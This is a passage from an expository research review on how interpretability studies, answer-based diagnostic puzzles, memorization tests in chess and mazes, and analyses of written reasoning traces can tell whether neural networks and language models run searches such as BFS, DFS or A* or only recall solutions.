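Some of these duplicates are less troubling than they seem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and a network with spare neurons may contain several working copies of a computation. The networks were also tiny and had no attention. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They suggest that researchers could sometimes accept several explanations if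 each one predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. That may be reasonable for correcting an error, but researchers can't tell whether a network searches unless the explanations at least agree on that.

A match between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can also come from the map researchers use to relate them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm perfectly with any deep neural network. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the activations retain all the information in the input. An unrestricted map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. In the experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights scored nearly perfectly on the intervention test, and the maps worked on inputs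 they hadn't been fitted to.

If a network's first layer only preserves the example graph's list of edges, one map could compute a DFS stack from that list and another could compute a BFS queue. Both maps might pass a test on new graphs even though the network performed neither search.

### Layers without an order of visits

A transformer's layers may not visit nodes in any order that could be discovered. For example, a network could store, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it. Each set starts with the node's direct successors. In the next layer, the network expands every set by adding the sets of the nodes already in it.

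| Node | Reachable in one step | Reachable in up to two steps |
|---|---|---|
| S | A, B | A, B, C, D, E, G |
| A | C, D | C, D |
| B | E, G | E, G |

The network updates all the sets at once. The set for S gains A and B first, then C, D, E and G together, as in a BFS. But a researcher who looked for nodes that can reach the goal would find B first and S in the next layer, which is the order of backward chaining. Both descriptions fit the same computation, and it's hard to see what further fact could make either one the real order.

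On deeper graphs, the network no longer resembles BFS. Each layer doubles its reach, from one step to two, four and eight. The third doubling adds every node at distances five to eight in a single update, whereas BFS would add them one distance at a time. The network doesn't follow one branch to its end before trying another, as DFS would, either. Researchers have found a small trained transformer that merges paths across its layers in a similar way.

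Ma and Sojoudi's deeper constructions combine such doubling with written DFS. Before each move, the network checks which unvisited children can reach the goal within its horizon and takes the first of these in a fixed order. If there are none, it makes an ordinary DFS move. On the example graph, their two-layer network might write out several dead ends, but a three-layer network can check two steps ahead, so it writes only B, G, just as a network that recalled the route would. However, the construction lets each position read later positions as well as earlier ones, so it doesn't apply directly to standard language models.

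### What narrows the candidates

Limits on what an architecture can compute rule out some algorithms before any experiment. For example, Ma and Sojoudi's bound for DFS on dense graphs with N nodes requires a single layer to have a size of order N², where size is roughly the number of bits the layer can deliver to one position.

The proof models the network as a communication game. Alice has M edges and hides one bit in the target of each. Bob knows which edge matters and must work out its bit from a single message, which Alice sends without knowing which edge it is. Her message needs on the order of M bits, because Bob might need the bit for any edge. The same constraint applies to a one-layer transformer, because it hasn't yet linked targets to their sources and so must send the final position enough information about all of them. A dense graph has on the order of N² edges, which gives the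 bound.

With two layers, a size of order N log N is enough to run DFS, compared with the N² bound for one layer. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 instead of a million. If a one-layer network well below the N² bound writes valid DFS traces on a set of test graphs, it must fail on some other dense graph. The two-layer result rules out much less, because a network of that size could also be running BFS.

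The construction suggests what to look for in a two-layer network. One attention head gives a high score to unvisited children of the current node and cancels the score of those already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the parent, so the network backtracks only when no unvisited child remains. If a trained network worked this way, ablating the backtracking head should prevent the return from C to A but not the move from A to C. A researcher can make this prediction in advance, and it is much more specific than predicting a drop in accuracy.

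Knowing how a network learned can also narrow the possibilities. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer that explores a hidden tree, seeing only where it has been and whether it has hit a dead end, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. They proved that this training can produce random depth-first search, which picks an untried child at random and backs up when none remain. Training on one-level trees wasn't enough, because the network didn't learn to leave an exhausted branch. After further training on two-level trees, it also succeeded on deeper ones, so it wasn't replaying memorized routes.

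The rules of the task explain part of this outcome. An episode ends if the network repeats an action at the same node. If it goes from S to A and back up before trying C and D, it can never return to A, so BFS would fail. Yang and colleagues show that when the goal is equally likely to lie down each branch, every policy that always succeeds takes the same number of steps on average, so the reward doesn't favor any order of children. When some branches are likelier and later rewards count for less, the best policy is a ranked DFS that tries the likeliest child first. A few traces of ranked DFS could easily be mistaken for heuristic search because, as in the clicking task, the two differ only once a branch turns out badly.

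Random DFS also shows why a single run may be poor evidence. On the example graph, it chooses B first in half of all runs and then G in half of those, so a quarter of its runs visit S, B, G, the same order as a well-informed heuristic search. Ten independent runs that all visited S, B, G would be stronger evidence against random DFS, which would produce ten such runs about once in a million attempts.

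Researchers who use activations as evidence can restrict themselves to linear maps. A linear map can only add up weighted activations, so it has far less scope to carry out a search of its own. But a network may encode its frontier non-linearly, especially in early layers. Davies and Khakzar point out that the usual argument for linear probes applies mainly to the final layer, which has to put information into a form that a linear readout can use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore recommends deciding case by case, weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If DFS fits that copy equally well, the match is not evidence of what training produced.

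Interventions help most when the candidate algorithms predict different effects. For example, one could remove B from a stored frontier. BFS should then move on to C, while DFS should visit C and D as before and fail only when it needs to return to B. Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations remained even after choosing the simplest circuit. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

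New inputs can separate algorithms that agree on the original ones. Suppose the goal is three steps from S through A but only two through B. A look-ahead DFS with a horizon of three steps accepts both A and B, and picks A if it tries them alphabetically, whereas BFS returns the route through B. Longer routes can also test what each layer computes. A ten-layer network that searched one level per layer could only find routes of up to about ten steps, while one that doubled its search depth at each layer could find much longer ones.

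## Evidence from final answers

A final answer can help distinguish two strategies only if they return different answers. On the example graph, every strategy returns S-B-G because no other route leads to G. A small change to the graph can make the strategies return different routes, and a researcher can then compare a network's answers with those routes.

### Building a diagnostic problem

Suppose we add an edge from C to G, so that two routes lead to the goal. Alphabetical DFS reaches G through A and C, so it returns S-A-C-G. BFS finds G while expanding B, before it expands C, so it returns S-B-G. The modified graph is therefore a diagnostic problem for these two algorithms.

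Networks make mistakes, so one answer doesn't prove which algorithm a network runs. Suppose the network only ever gives one of these two answers, and its answer differs from its algorithm's 10% of the time. Then the probability of S-B-G is 0.9 under BFS and 0.1 under DFS, so each such answer multiplies the odds in favor of BFS by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three such answers on different graphs multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If one of the three had matched DFS instead, the odds would have risen only by a factor of 9. The graphs have to differ because a deterministic network would repeat its mistake when given the same input.

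These odds only compare BFS with DFS. A network that had memorized a rule for producing shortest paths would also answer S-B-G, so each such answer supports that explanation as much as it supports BFS. The same is true of greedy best-first search with the estimates used earlier, and of DFS in reverse alphabetical order. Random DFS goes to A first in half of its runs, so it returns each route half the time. An S-B-G answer therefore multiplies the odds of BFS over random DFS by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and it would take 12 such answers, not three, to multiply them by more than 729.

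A researcher may therefore need a different problem for each pair of candidates. For example, to distinguish BFS from greedy best-first search, the researcher could use a maze with a square that is close to the goal but separated from it by a long wall. A greedy search that estimates distance in a straight line would head for that square and return a long route around the wall, while BFS would return the shorter route.

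Final answers can't distinguish BFS from a perfect shortest-path rule on problems with a single shortest path, because both always return that path. Problems with several shortest paths may be more informative, because the order in which a search tries its options determines which path it finds first.

### Which solution a language model gives by default

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) used this idea to study language models. Its puzzles work like this smaller one. Ann, Bob and Cy must each take a different room out of 1, 2 and 3, and Cy can't have room 3. There are four solutions. A depth-first search that places people in name order puts Ann in room 1 and Bob in room 2, finds no room for Cy, backs up, and moves Bob to room 3 so that Cy can have room 2. A search that starts with whoever has the fewest possible rooms puts Cy in room 1, Ann in room 2 and Bob in room 3. Both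 searches are depth-first and try the rooms in numerical order, but they return different solutions.

In the main task, five entities each take one of five values, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six solutions. Hou and Tang gave each puzzle to a model 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent one made up 58% to 72% of the valid answers, compared with about 26% if the model had chosen at random. When an added fact left only one solution, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time on average, so an inability to find the other solutions doesn't explain their preference for one.

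To explain this preference, Hou and Tang compared eight procedures on an initial set of answers. Seven were depth-first searches that differed in which entity they filled next. For every model, the procedure that best matched the answers was the one that filled the entities with the fewest initial candidates first. Hou and Tang then created 48 new puzzles, presented each in four ways, and recorded every procedure's prediction before generating any answers. The test used the 150 or so of the 192 presentations where fewest-candidates-first and name order predicted different solutions.

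Fewest-candidates-first matched more answers than name order in all four models. The difference was 37 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 36 for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, 26 for gpt-oss-20b and 40 for gpt-oss-120b. In the first three models, fewest-candidates-first matched 42% to 48% of answers and name order matched 11% to 16%. About four in ten answers matched neither prediction, so fewest-candidates-first is far from a complete account of what the models do.

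Hou and Tang also changed the order of the values. If the small puzzle listed the rooms as 3, 2, 1, a fewest-candidates-first search would put Cy in room 2, Ann in room 3 and Bob in room 1. In the experiment, they replaced the numbered values with arbitrary words so that a model couldn't fall back on numerical order. Reversing the declared order of the values in the prompt shifted answers towards the newly predicted solution by 38 to 42 points in the three models tested. Reversing the order of each entity's exclusions shifted them by only 4 to 7 points. A search of this kind should show such a difference, because it tries the values in their declared order but has to check every exclusion regardless of order.

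The models could also follow a different order when the prompt specified one. Instructions that set the order of both entities and values moved answers towards the corresponding solution by 39 to 72 points. Fewest-candidates-first is therefore unlikely to be the only procedure available to them.

Hou and Tang say that their rule describes outputs, not internal computation, so it doesn't show that the models run a depth-first search. They also can't tell whether a model counts candidates or just starts with the entity that the prompt mentions most, because each exclusion removes one candidate and adds one mention. In the small puzzle, Cy has the fewest possible rooms and is also the only person named in the puzzle's rule. A model could give the predicted answer without searching, by filling in Cy first and then giving everyone else the next free room. This procedure never reaches a dead end,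 so the answer can't show whether the model would have backed up from one.

In a small sample of the models' written reasoning, the first value tried was the one the model's predicted procedure would try first in 18 of 23 responses from Olmo, but only 13 of 24 from Qwen and 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b. When Hou and Tang made the models answer without writing any reasoning, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. The preference for fewest-candidates-first also weakened in the three models where they could measure it. This default may therefore depend on the written reasoning, although the test also gave the models very little room to answer and supplied the start of the answer.

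Puzzles that look varied may also fail to show which algorithm a network runs. Hou and Tang removed clues from 48 logic puzzles about people living in a row of houses, so that each had two to four solutions. They compared three procedures, which fill the grid by house, by attribute or by fewest remaining candidates, and all three returned the same solution on 41 of the 48 puzzles. The models' default answers could therefore do little to distinguish the procedures, however often the researchers sampled them.

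### Tests for memorization

Researchers test whether a network is recalling answers by changing the problem so that a stored answer no longer works. The table shows four changes to the graph that has the added edge from C to G. After each change, a network that had stored S-B-G would be wrong, while BFS would find the new shortest route. In every case, though, a correct answer could still have explanations other than BFS.

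| Change | BFS returns | What else could return this route |
|---|---|---|
| Rename B as K | S-K-G | A table that stores graph shapes and ignores names |
| Remove the edge from B to G | S-A-C-G | A stored second-best route |
| Put two new nodes between B and G | S-A-C-G | A learned rule that estimates distances |
| Move the goal to D | S-A-D | A separate stored route for each goal |

Relabelling is the easiest change to make, but it can change the answers of some search algorithms. If we swap the names A and B, alphabetical DFS enters the other branch first and returns the two-step route to G instead of the three-step one. A changed route is therefore not necessarily a sign of memorization, and researchers should work out which route each candidate algorithm would return under the new names.

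In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) used relabelling to test 11 models with up to about 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol, and then asked how two of them are related. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out unstated relationships, and did so equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names. This is good evidence that they weren't relying on knowledge of particular names. But each prompt contained only two relationships, so a model could answer by combining them, without choosing between paths.

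Testing on many new graphs can rule out a lookup table, but not a compact rule that works without searching. Testing on longer paths can reveal a rule that works only up to the lengths seen in training. But a network that searches may also fail on longer paths if it runs out of layers, or if small errors accumulate over many steps.

Psychologists first used blocked routes and changed rewards to find out whether rats and people had learned the layout of a maze or only a route through it. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adapted these tests for the language models of the time. In one prompt, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which contains $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which contains $50. The model has to choose the room that leads to the most money,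 which is room 2.

The researchers then changed part of the problem and asked again. In the changed-reward test, room 5 now contained $100, so the right choice became room 1. In the changed-connection test, room 3 now led to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, which also made room 1 the right choice. Other versions blocked a door on the best route or added a shortcut. The full set of tests used six graphs, some presented as networks of friends or objects instead of rooms.

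GPT-4, the strongest model overall, scored an average of 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 for two steps, 0.55 for three, and 0.47 on a test with paths of varying lengths. It scored 0.67 on the main changed-reward test, 0.60 when connections changed and 0.55 on detours. In larger graphs of several clusters, models could list which rooms were connected, but their routes used connections that didn't exist, were longer than necessary or went in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no general planning ability and might be reusing routes already spelled out in the prompt.

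These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the same problems of interpretation apply to newer models. On the six-room prompt, a model that guessed between rooms 1 and 2 would be right half the time. A system with a successor representation, which is a stored summary of which states follow which, could also pass the changed-reward test. It should fail when connections change, because its summary is then out of date, so blocked doors and new connections are the stronger tests. But even these tests are weaker for a language model than for a rat, because the model rereads the whole description with every question and could compute a new summary from it.

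Momennejad and colleagues also added a short description of BFS or DFS to GPT-4's prompt. This improved some scores on the clustered graphs, but not consistently. Higher scores wouldn't show that GPT-4 was running the named algorithm, since the instruction also told it to think carefully.

### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't check which problems a model saw in training. In chess, they can estimate this from public databases, which show how often each position has come up in play. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, the researchers played ten random moves for each side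 from the starting position and kept only positions missing from the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Five models released between March 2023 and February 2026 each suggested a move for every position, and all did worse as the positions became less familiar. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of positions reached by random play and 51.6% of positions with randomly placed pieces. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Some of Claude's failures in the last group were answers cut off at a length limit, but its rate was still 54.3% without them.

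Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence that the models fail to generalize, since the rules of chess are the same in every position. This is reasonable, but the rules may be harder to apply in some positions than in others. In one of their randomly arranged positions, White is in check, so only moves that deal with the check are legal, and two of the models overlooked it. They acknowledge that their three sets of positions differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. They did not test human players on the same positions, which would have helped to separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity.

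More reasoning improved play in every type of position. It reduced GPT-5's average loss per move, measured against the strong chess engine Stockfish, by 77% in familiar positions and 65% in randomly arranged ones. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a randomly arranged one, so its relative improvement per token was much smaller in the random positions. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mostly amplifies memorization. But a program that searched would also need more steps in a complicated position and might gain less from each one.

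This experiment distinguishes familiar problems from unfamiliar ones better than it distinguishes recall from search. A network could search in every position, but its search would fail on a strange board if it relied on familiar patterns to recognise legal moves. Another network could have learned a general rule for judging moves and apply it on any board without looking ahead.

### Strong play without explicit search

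A network can play chess very well even when no program searches on its behalf. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion examples to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To choose a move, a simple program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

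The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. The rating against people slightly overstates what the network could do alone. When its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, the researchers had Stockfish check this and choose among them, because the network might otherwise have switched between winning plans.

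The results on 10,000 chess puzzles show most clearly how little one can infer about search from a high score. The network found the complete solution to 95.4% of them. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with an explicit tree search, solved 95.6% with 400 simulations per move. A researcher who saw only these two scores could not tell which system used a search program.

Memorized positions can't explain the network's score either, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based judgments. This resembles the "amortized inference" that Eberle and colleagues proposed, because Stockfish did the searching in advance and the network learned to predict the results.

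Much smaller networks can also do well on puzzles. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on 13.4 million chess positions, mostly from puzzles, each paired with its best move. It solved 74.5% of a set of puzzles that required checkmate in one, two or three moves. ChessGPT, a language model with three billion parameters trained on chess games and websites, solved at most 16.7% with one attempt per move.

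Tang attributes such scores to pattern-matching. As evidence, the paper reports that a version of the small network trained only on positions from complete games solved 2.1% of the puzzles. But that version had only about 55,000 training positions, and its moves were legal only 28% of the time. It may have failed because it had too little training data, so the comparison doesn't establish what the successful version was doing.

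Final moves can be more informative if researchers score only the positions where a simple rule goes wrong. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) do this for three games, including a small version of Othello, in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*. A beginner's rule in Othello is to flip as many discs as possible. The researchers count only positions where a search rates the move that flips the most discs clearly below the best alternative, and check how often a player chooses a better move. A player who regularly does so isn't following the beginner's rule, but may be either searching or following a better rule they have learned, such as keeping many moves available for later.

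Ruoss and colleagues' network could also be searching internally. "Without explicit search" means that no program around the network explores sequences of moves, but the network has 16 layers in which it could do so. The researchers point out that transformers may repeat steps of computation across their layers. When they varied the depth of a smaller network while keeping its number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight and 81% with 16, and 32 layers brought no further gain. More layers might allow a deeper search or just a better judgment of the position. Other researchers have since found signs of internal look-ahead in a different chess network by examining its activations.

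## Evidence from written reasoning

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which may contain evidence of how they searched that a chess rating or puzzle score doesn't. If the trace lists the states a model considered, a researcher can compare their order with the order in which BFS, DFS or A\* would visit them. The comparison is only useful if the model's answer depends on the search it wrote down.

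### Models trained to write out a search

Models trained on search traces are a sensible starting point because the researchers know which algorithm they were trying to teach. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game similar to the Game of 24 in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They ran search programs on Countdown problems, wrote out each run as a single string, and trained a transformer from scratch on the strings.

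*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example of the format, with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. A depth-first search multiplies 2 by 5, which leaves 3 and 10. It tries 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7, both wrong, and returns to the start. Multiplying 2 by 3 leaves 5 and 6, which lead only to 11 and 1. Finally, 2 + 3 leaves 5 and 5, which add up to 10. The string includes all the dead ends and a line for each return to an earlier state. A breadth-first search would have listed the numbers left by every possible first operation before trying a second, so 13 would have appeared after the pair 5 and 5.

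In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on traces of A\*. The traces record each state that A\* adds to the frontier or expands, with its cost so far and estimated remaining cost. On the example graph, a trace would show A\* adding A (1 and 2) and B (1 and 1), expanding B, adding E (2 and 1) and G (2 and 0), and expanding G. Such a trace is easy to check. If it showed A expanded before B, it would not follow A\*, because A has the higher total (3 rather than 2).

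Lehnert and colleagues then trained the model further on shorter traces that still ended in an optimal plan. The resulting model, Searchformer, needed fewer search steps than the A\* program it had learned from. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) point out that no algorithm with the same estimates can expand fewer states than A\* if those estimates satisfy a consistency condition. If that condition held here, Searchformer must have learned better estimates, left part of its search unwritten, or given up A\*'s guarantee of an optimal plan. In each case, calling it A\* would be misleading.

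Opedal and colleagues trained language models to write logical proofs guided by A\*. They found that the trace must record which facts each step combined, as well as additions and expansions, because a conclusion may rest on several earlier facts. With this added, a three-billion-parameter Llama model went from almost no correct proofs to as many as 93.5% on one dataset. Checking every deduction shows that a proof is valid, but not that the model chose its deductions in the order A\* would.

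In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model follows the search it learned from. Their version of Countdown starts with four numbers, and each step combines two of them using one of four operations. There are six possible pairs at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible sequences. They trained one small transformer on DFS traces and another on correct solutions alone. For each problem, they counted how many wrong final results came before the right one.

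The model trained on DFS traces made many mistakes on the problems where DFS did, and when both were allowed the same number of mistakes, they solved much the same problems. This is better evidence than how the model's text looks, because the number of dead ends a search reaches on a problem depends on the order in which it tries its options. The other model solved most problems within ten attempts and didn't follow the DFS pattern. Qin and colleagues conclude that it had learned a more efficient way to search. But its attempts were independent samples with no search written in them, so it may only have learned which combinations tend to work.

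Qin and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of 32 BFS and DFS strategies. It scored higher than the model trained only on DFS and nearly as high as perfect execution of the mixture would have. Knowing the training data narrows the algorithm down to 32 candidates at best, and the model might use a different one on each problem. The researchers reported the model's accuracy but did not report which strategy it followed. One could find out by calculating how probable each trace is under each of the 32 strategies, as Jain and colleagues did for people's clicks.

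Two further experiments in the same study show that knowing which algorithm produced the training traces is not always enough to know which algorithm the model runs. In one, the researchers left the last search step out of the DFS traces. A model trained on the shortened traces solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original model, so it could evidently work out the missing step across its layers. Its text is therefore an incomplete list of the states it checked.

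In the other experiment, they gave the DFS model reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct solutions. The model then solved nearly 70% of test problems, compared with 57% for the DFS program behind its training data, and its mistakes matched those of DFS less closely. Gandhi and colleagues had seen a similar effect after further training, when their models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

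A model can also write a faulty search and still find the right answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested transformers trained on A\* traces and used a program to check whether the traces they wrote followed the rules of A\*. The correlation between valid traces and correct solutions weakened as the problems became harder. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made solutions more accurate without necessarily making the traces more valid. Accuracy rose even in models that had been trained on traces from other problems, though the traces these models wrote remained mostly invalid.

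A model that writes an invalid A\* trace can't have found its route by carrying out exactly the search it wrote. But one wrong step invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens, and the correct steps may still have helped the model find the route. The results from swapped traces are harder to explain this way, because a search of the wrong maze should be little help in solving the right one.

### Extracting search trees from ordinary prose

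Most language models reason in ordinary prose, without marking which state they are expanding. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to turn such prose into search trees. The study used four-in-a-row, which van Opheusden and colleagues had used to model human search. The game probably appears much less often in training data than chess, so models have less to recall.

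Chen and colleagues had each pair of 27 models play four games, for 1,404 games in all. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces over 1,092 games.

GPT-5 read each trace and listed every move the model had considered, along with the replies it expected. For example, a model might consider the square in row 2, column 4, expect its opponent to answer in one of two places, and then consider another square without predicting a reply. The resulting tree has two branches, one with two replies below it and one with none. A program that just collected coordinates overcounted the moves, finding 18.1 per trace where a human reader counted 6.3, because the models also name squares when they describe the board.

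To check the extraction, a person drew the trees for 140 traces, ten from each model. The researchers scored the similarity of two trees as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (nodes in the larger tree)

If one tree has eight nodes and the other lacks one of them, their similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. GPT-5's trees had a similarity of 0.956 to the human ones. The two matched exactly in 75% of traces and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. GPT-5 found 97% of the first moves but only 84% of the moves at depth four. It also added more spurious moves at that depth, so its errors didn't make the trees systematically shallower.

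These trees closely resemble Newell and Simon's problem behavior graphs, but they leave out the order of events. Suppose a model names moves A and B, then considers the replies to A, then the replies to B, as in BFS. The extraction attaches each reply to the move it answers. It would produce the same tree for a model that finished with A before mentioning B, as in DFS. The method therefore shows how widely and how far ahead a model looked, but it can't distinguish BFS from DFS.

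Models that wrote larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, with its weights unchanged, also wrote larger trees and won more when the researchers raised its reasoning setting. The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate, and depth did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for that number. But this comparison rests on only 14 models, and those that considered more first moves also tended to look further ahead, so the two effects are hard to separate.

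The models' average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player, and individual models averaged from 1.00 to 3.48. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimate that human players search four to six plies deep, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models search less deeply than people. They acknowledge that the two figures come from different procedures. The human trees are inferred from moves, while the models' trees contain only what the models wrote. A fairer comparison would extract trees from people thinking aloud while they play.

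### Four rules for using the tree

A model might write down a tree but use little of it to choose a move. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for turning the written tree into a choice. Each rule scores a position s with h(s), a weighted count of patterns much like the one in van Opheusden and colleagues' model. The rules differ in how they calculate the value V of each candidate move.

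| Rule | Value of position s |
|---|---|
| Full tree | V(s) = h(s) if the trace goes no further; otherwise max V(s′) if the model moves next, or min V(s′) if the opponent does |
| Myopic | V(s) = h(s) for the position right after each candidate move |
| Discount | V(s) = h(s) if the trace goes no further; otherwise (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max V(s′), or the same with min if the opponent moves next |
| No tree | V(s) = h(s) for the position after every legal move, whether or not the trace mentions it |

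Here s′ stands for the positions that the trace considers after s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the discount rule is the same as the myopic rule, and at γ = 1 it is the same as the full-tree rule. The probability of choosing a move is then

P(sᵢ) = exp(V(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(V(sⱼ))

Suppose a model considers two moves. The position after move A scores 2, but the model considers two possible replies, which would leave scores of −1 and 1.5. The position after move B scores 1, and the model considers no replies. Under the full-tree rule, A is worth −1 because the opponent would pick the reply that is worse for the model, so the model should prefer B. Under the myopic rule, A is worth 2, so the model should prefer A. A model chooses A with probability 0.73 if it follows the myopic rule and 0.12 if it follows the full-tree rule. Choosing A therefore favors the myopic rule by about six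 to one.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all thirteen models with enough usable turns for this analysis. When the two rules predicted different moves, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues found that people's moves fit a tree search better than a myopic rule.

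Chen and colleagues ran a model-recovery check to test whether their fitting procedure favored the myopic rule whatever the models were doing. They used each language model's own trees to simulate choices under each of the two rules, then fitted both rules to the simulated choices. The procedure correctly identified the full-tree rule for all 13 models and the myopic rule for all but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had only 211 usable turns.

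This check assumes that h(s) scores positions as the language models do. If its scores for later positions were inaccurate, the full-tree rule could fit badly even for a model that relied on those positions. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, replacing the original patterns with 14 pattern counts that were more general. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them, reaching 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44. They describe these values as small. In the example above, though, a γ of 0.44 lowers A's value to 0.68 and makes B the better move, so at least one model may have given its expected replies some weight.

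The myopic rule also accounts for the future indirectly. It can weight the opponent's threats differently from the model's own. Three opposing pieces in an open row matter only because the opponent could complete the row next turn, so a model can learn to react to that pattern without considering the opponent's reply. Models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more often.

All three rules that used the written tree predicted moves better than the rule that did not use it. Part of this advantage arises because the researchers dropped turns on which the chosen move was missing from the tree. Guessing at random between two candidates in the tree would then be right half the time, compared with one time in 30 for guessing among 30 legal moves.

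### Removing parts of a trace

The written tree could correlate with the move even if the model had chosen its move before writing anything. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the traces of three models and checked whether the moves changed. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph with the candidate move and search depth it covered. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave each model its shortened trace as its own reasoning, and made it answer immediately.

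They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because the player could otherwise have just repeated it. Deleting only those paragraphs changed 0.0% to 2.1% of moves. They also tried deleting everything about the chosen move or, for comparison, everything about the rejected move discussed most in the trace. Each cell in the table gives the share of moves that changed in each of the three models.

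| Edit | Chosen move | Rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Restore paragraphs that mention only the model's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also restore paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the move, because deleting the chosen branch changed the answer in at least a third of cases in two models and just under a third in the other. In the remaining cases, the model chose the same move even though the branch supporting it was gone. It may have worked the move out again from the board, or it may have had no good alternative.

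Chen and colleagues also conclude that the deeper parts of the text have a negligible effect, but their experiment supports this less firmly. A paragraph such as "this move looks strong" mentions only the first move, so they would restore it along with the shallow analysis. If the model wrote that verdict after looking three plies ahead, the restored text would still contain the result of the deeper search. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to reread the deeper lines once this text is in place, but those lines may still have influenced the model when it first wrote them.

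Changing the deeper lines would be a more direct test than deleting them. A researcher could rewrite a trace so that the opponent's reply to move A wins the game, remove any later verdict on A, and let the model continue reasoning. A model that passes values up its tree should reject A, while a myopic model should still play it.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write deep lines without using them. Attention may fail to bring together values scattered over a long text. The model may follow some other rule, such as responding to the most obvious threat. Or its predictions of later positions may be so unreliable that ignoring them is sensible. In that case, giving the model correct diagrams of those positions should make it rely on them more. They add that models, unlike people, face little pressure to save effort, so deliberation that makes no difference can persist.

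The study covered only four-in-a-row, a game in which counting patterns on the board works well. In a maze with no useful estimate of distance, a model cannot tell from the first step alone whether a path is good. A model that is myopic in four-in-a-row might therefore still follow its written search in a maze.

### Other ways to code a trace

Researchers can also label each sentence by what it does instead of by which state it concerns. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses categories such as exploring, implementing and verifying, which Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people thinking aloud about mathematics. GPT-5 sorted 410,991 sentences from 15 models into these categories, and agreed with human annotators on 86% of a test set. The labels can show that a model explores early and checks its work late, but not which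 state it moved to from a given state.

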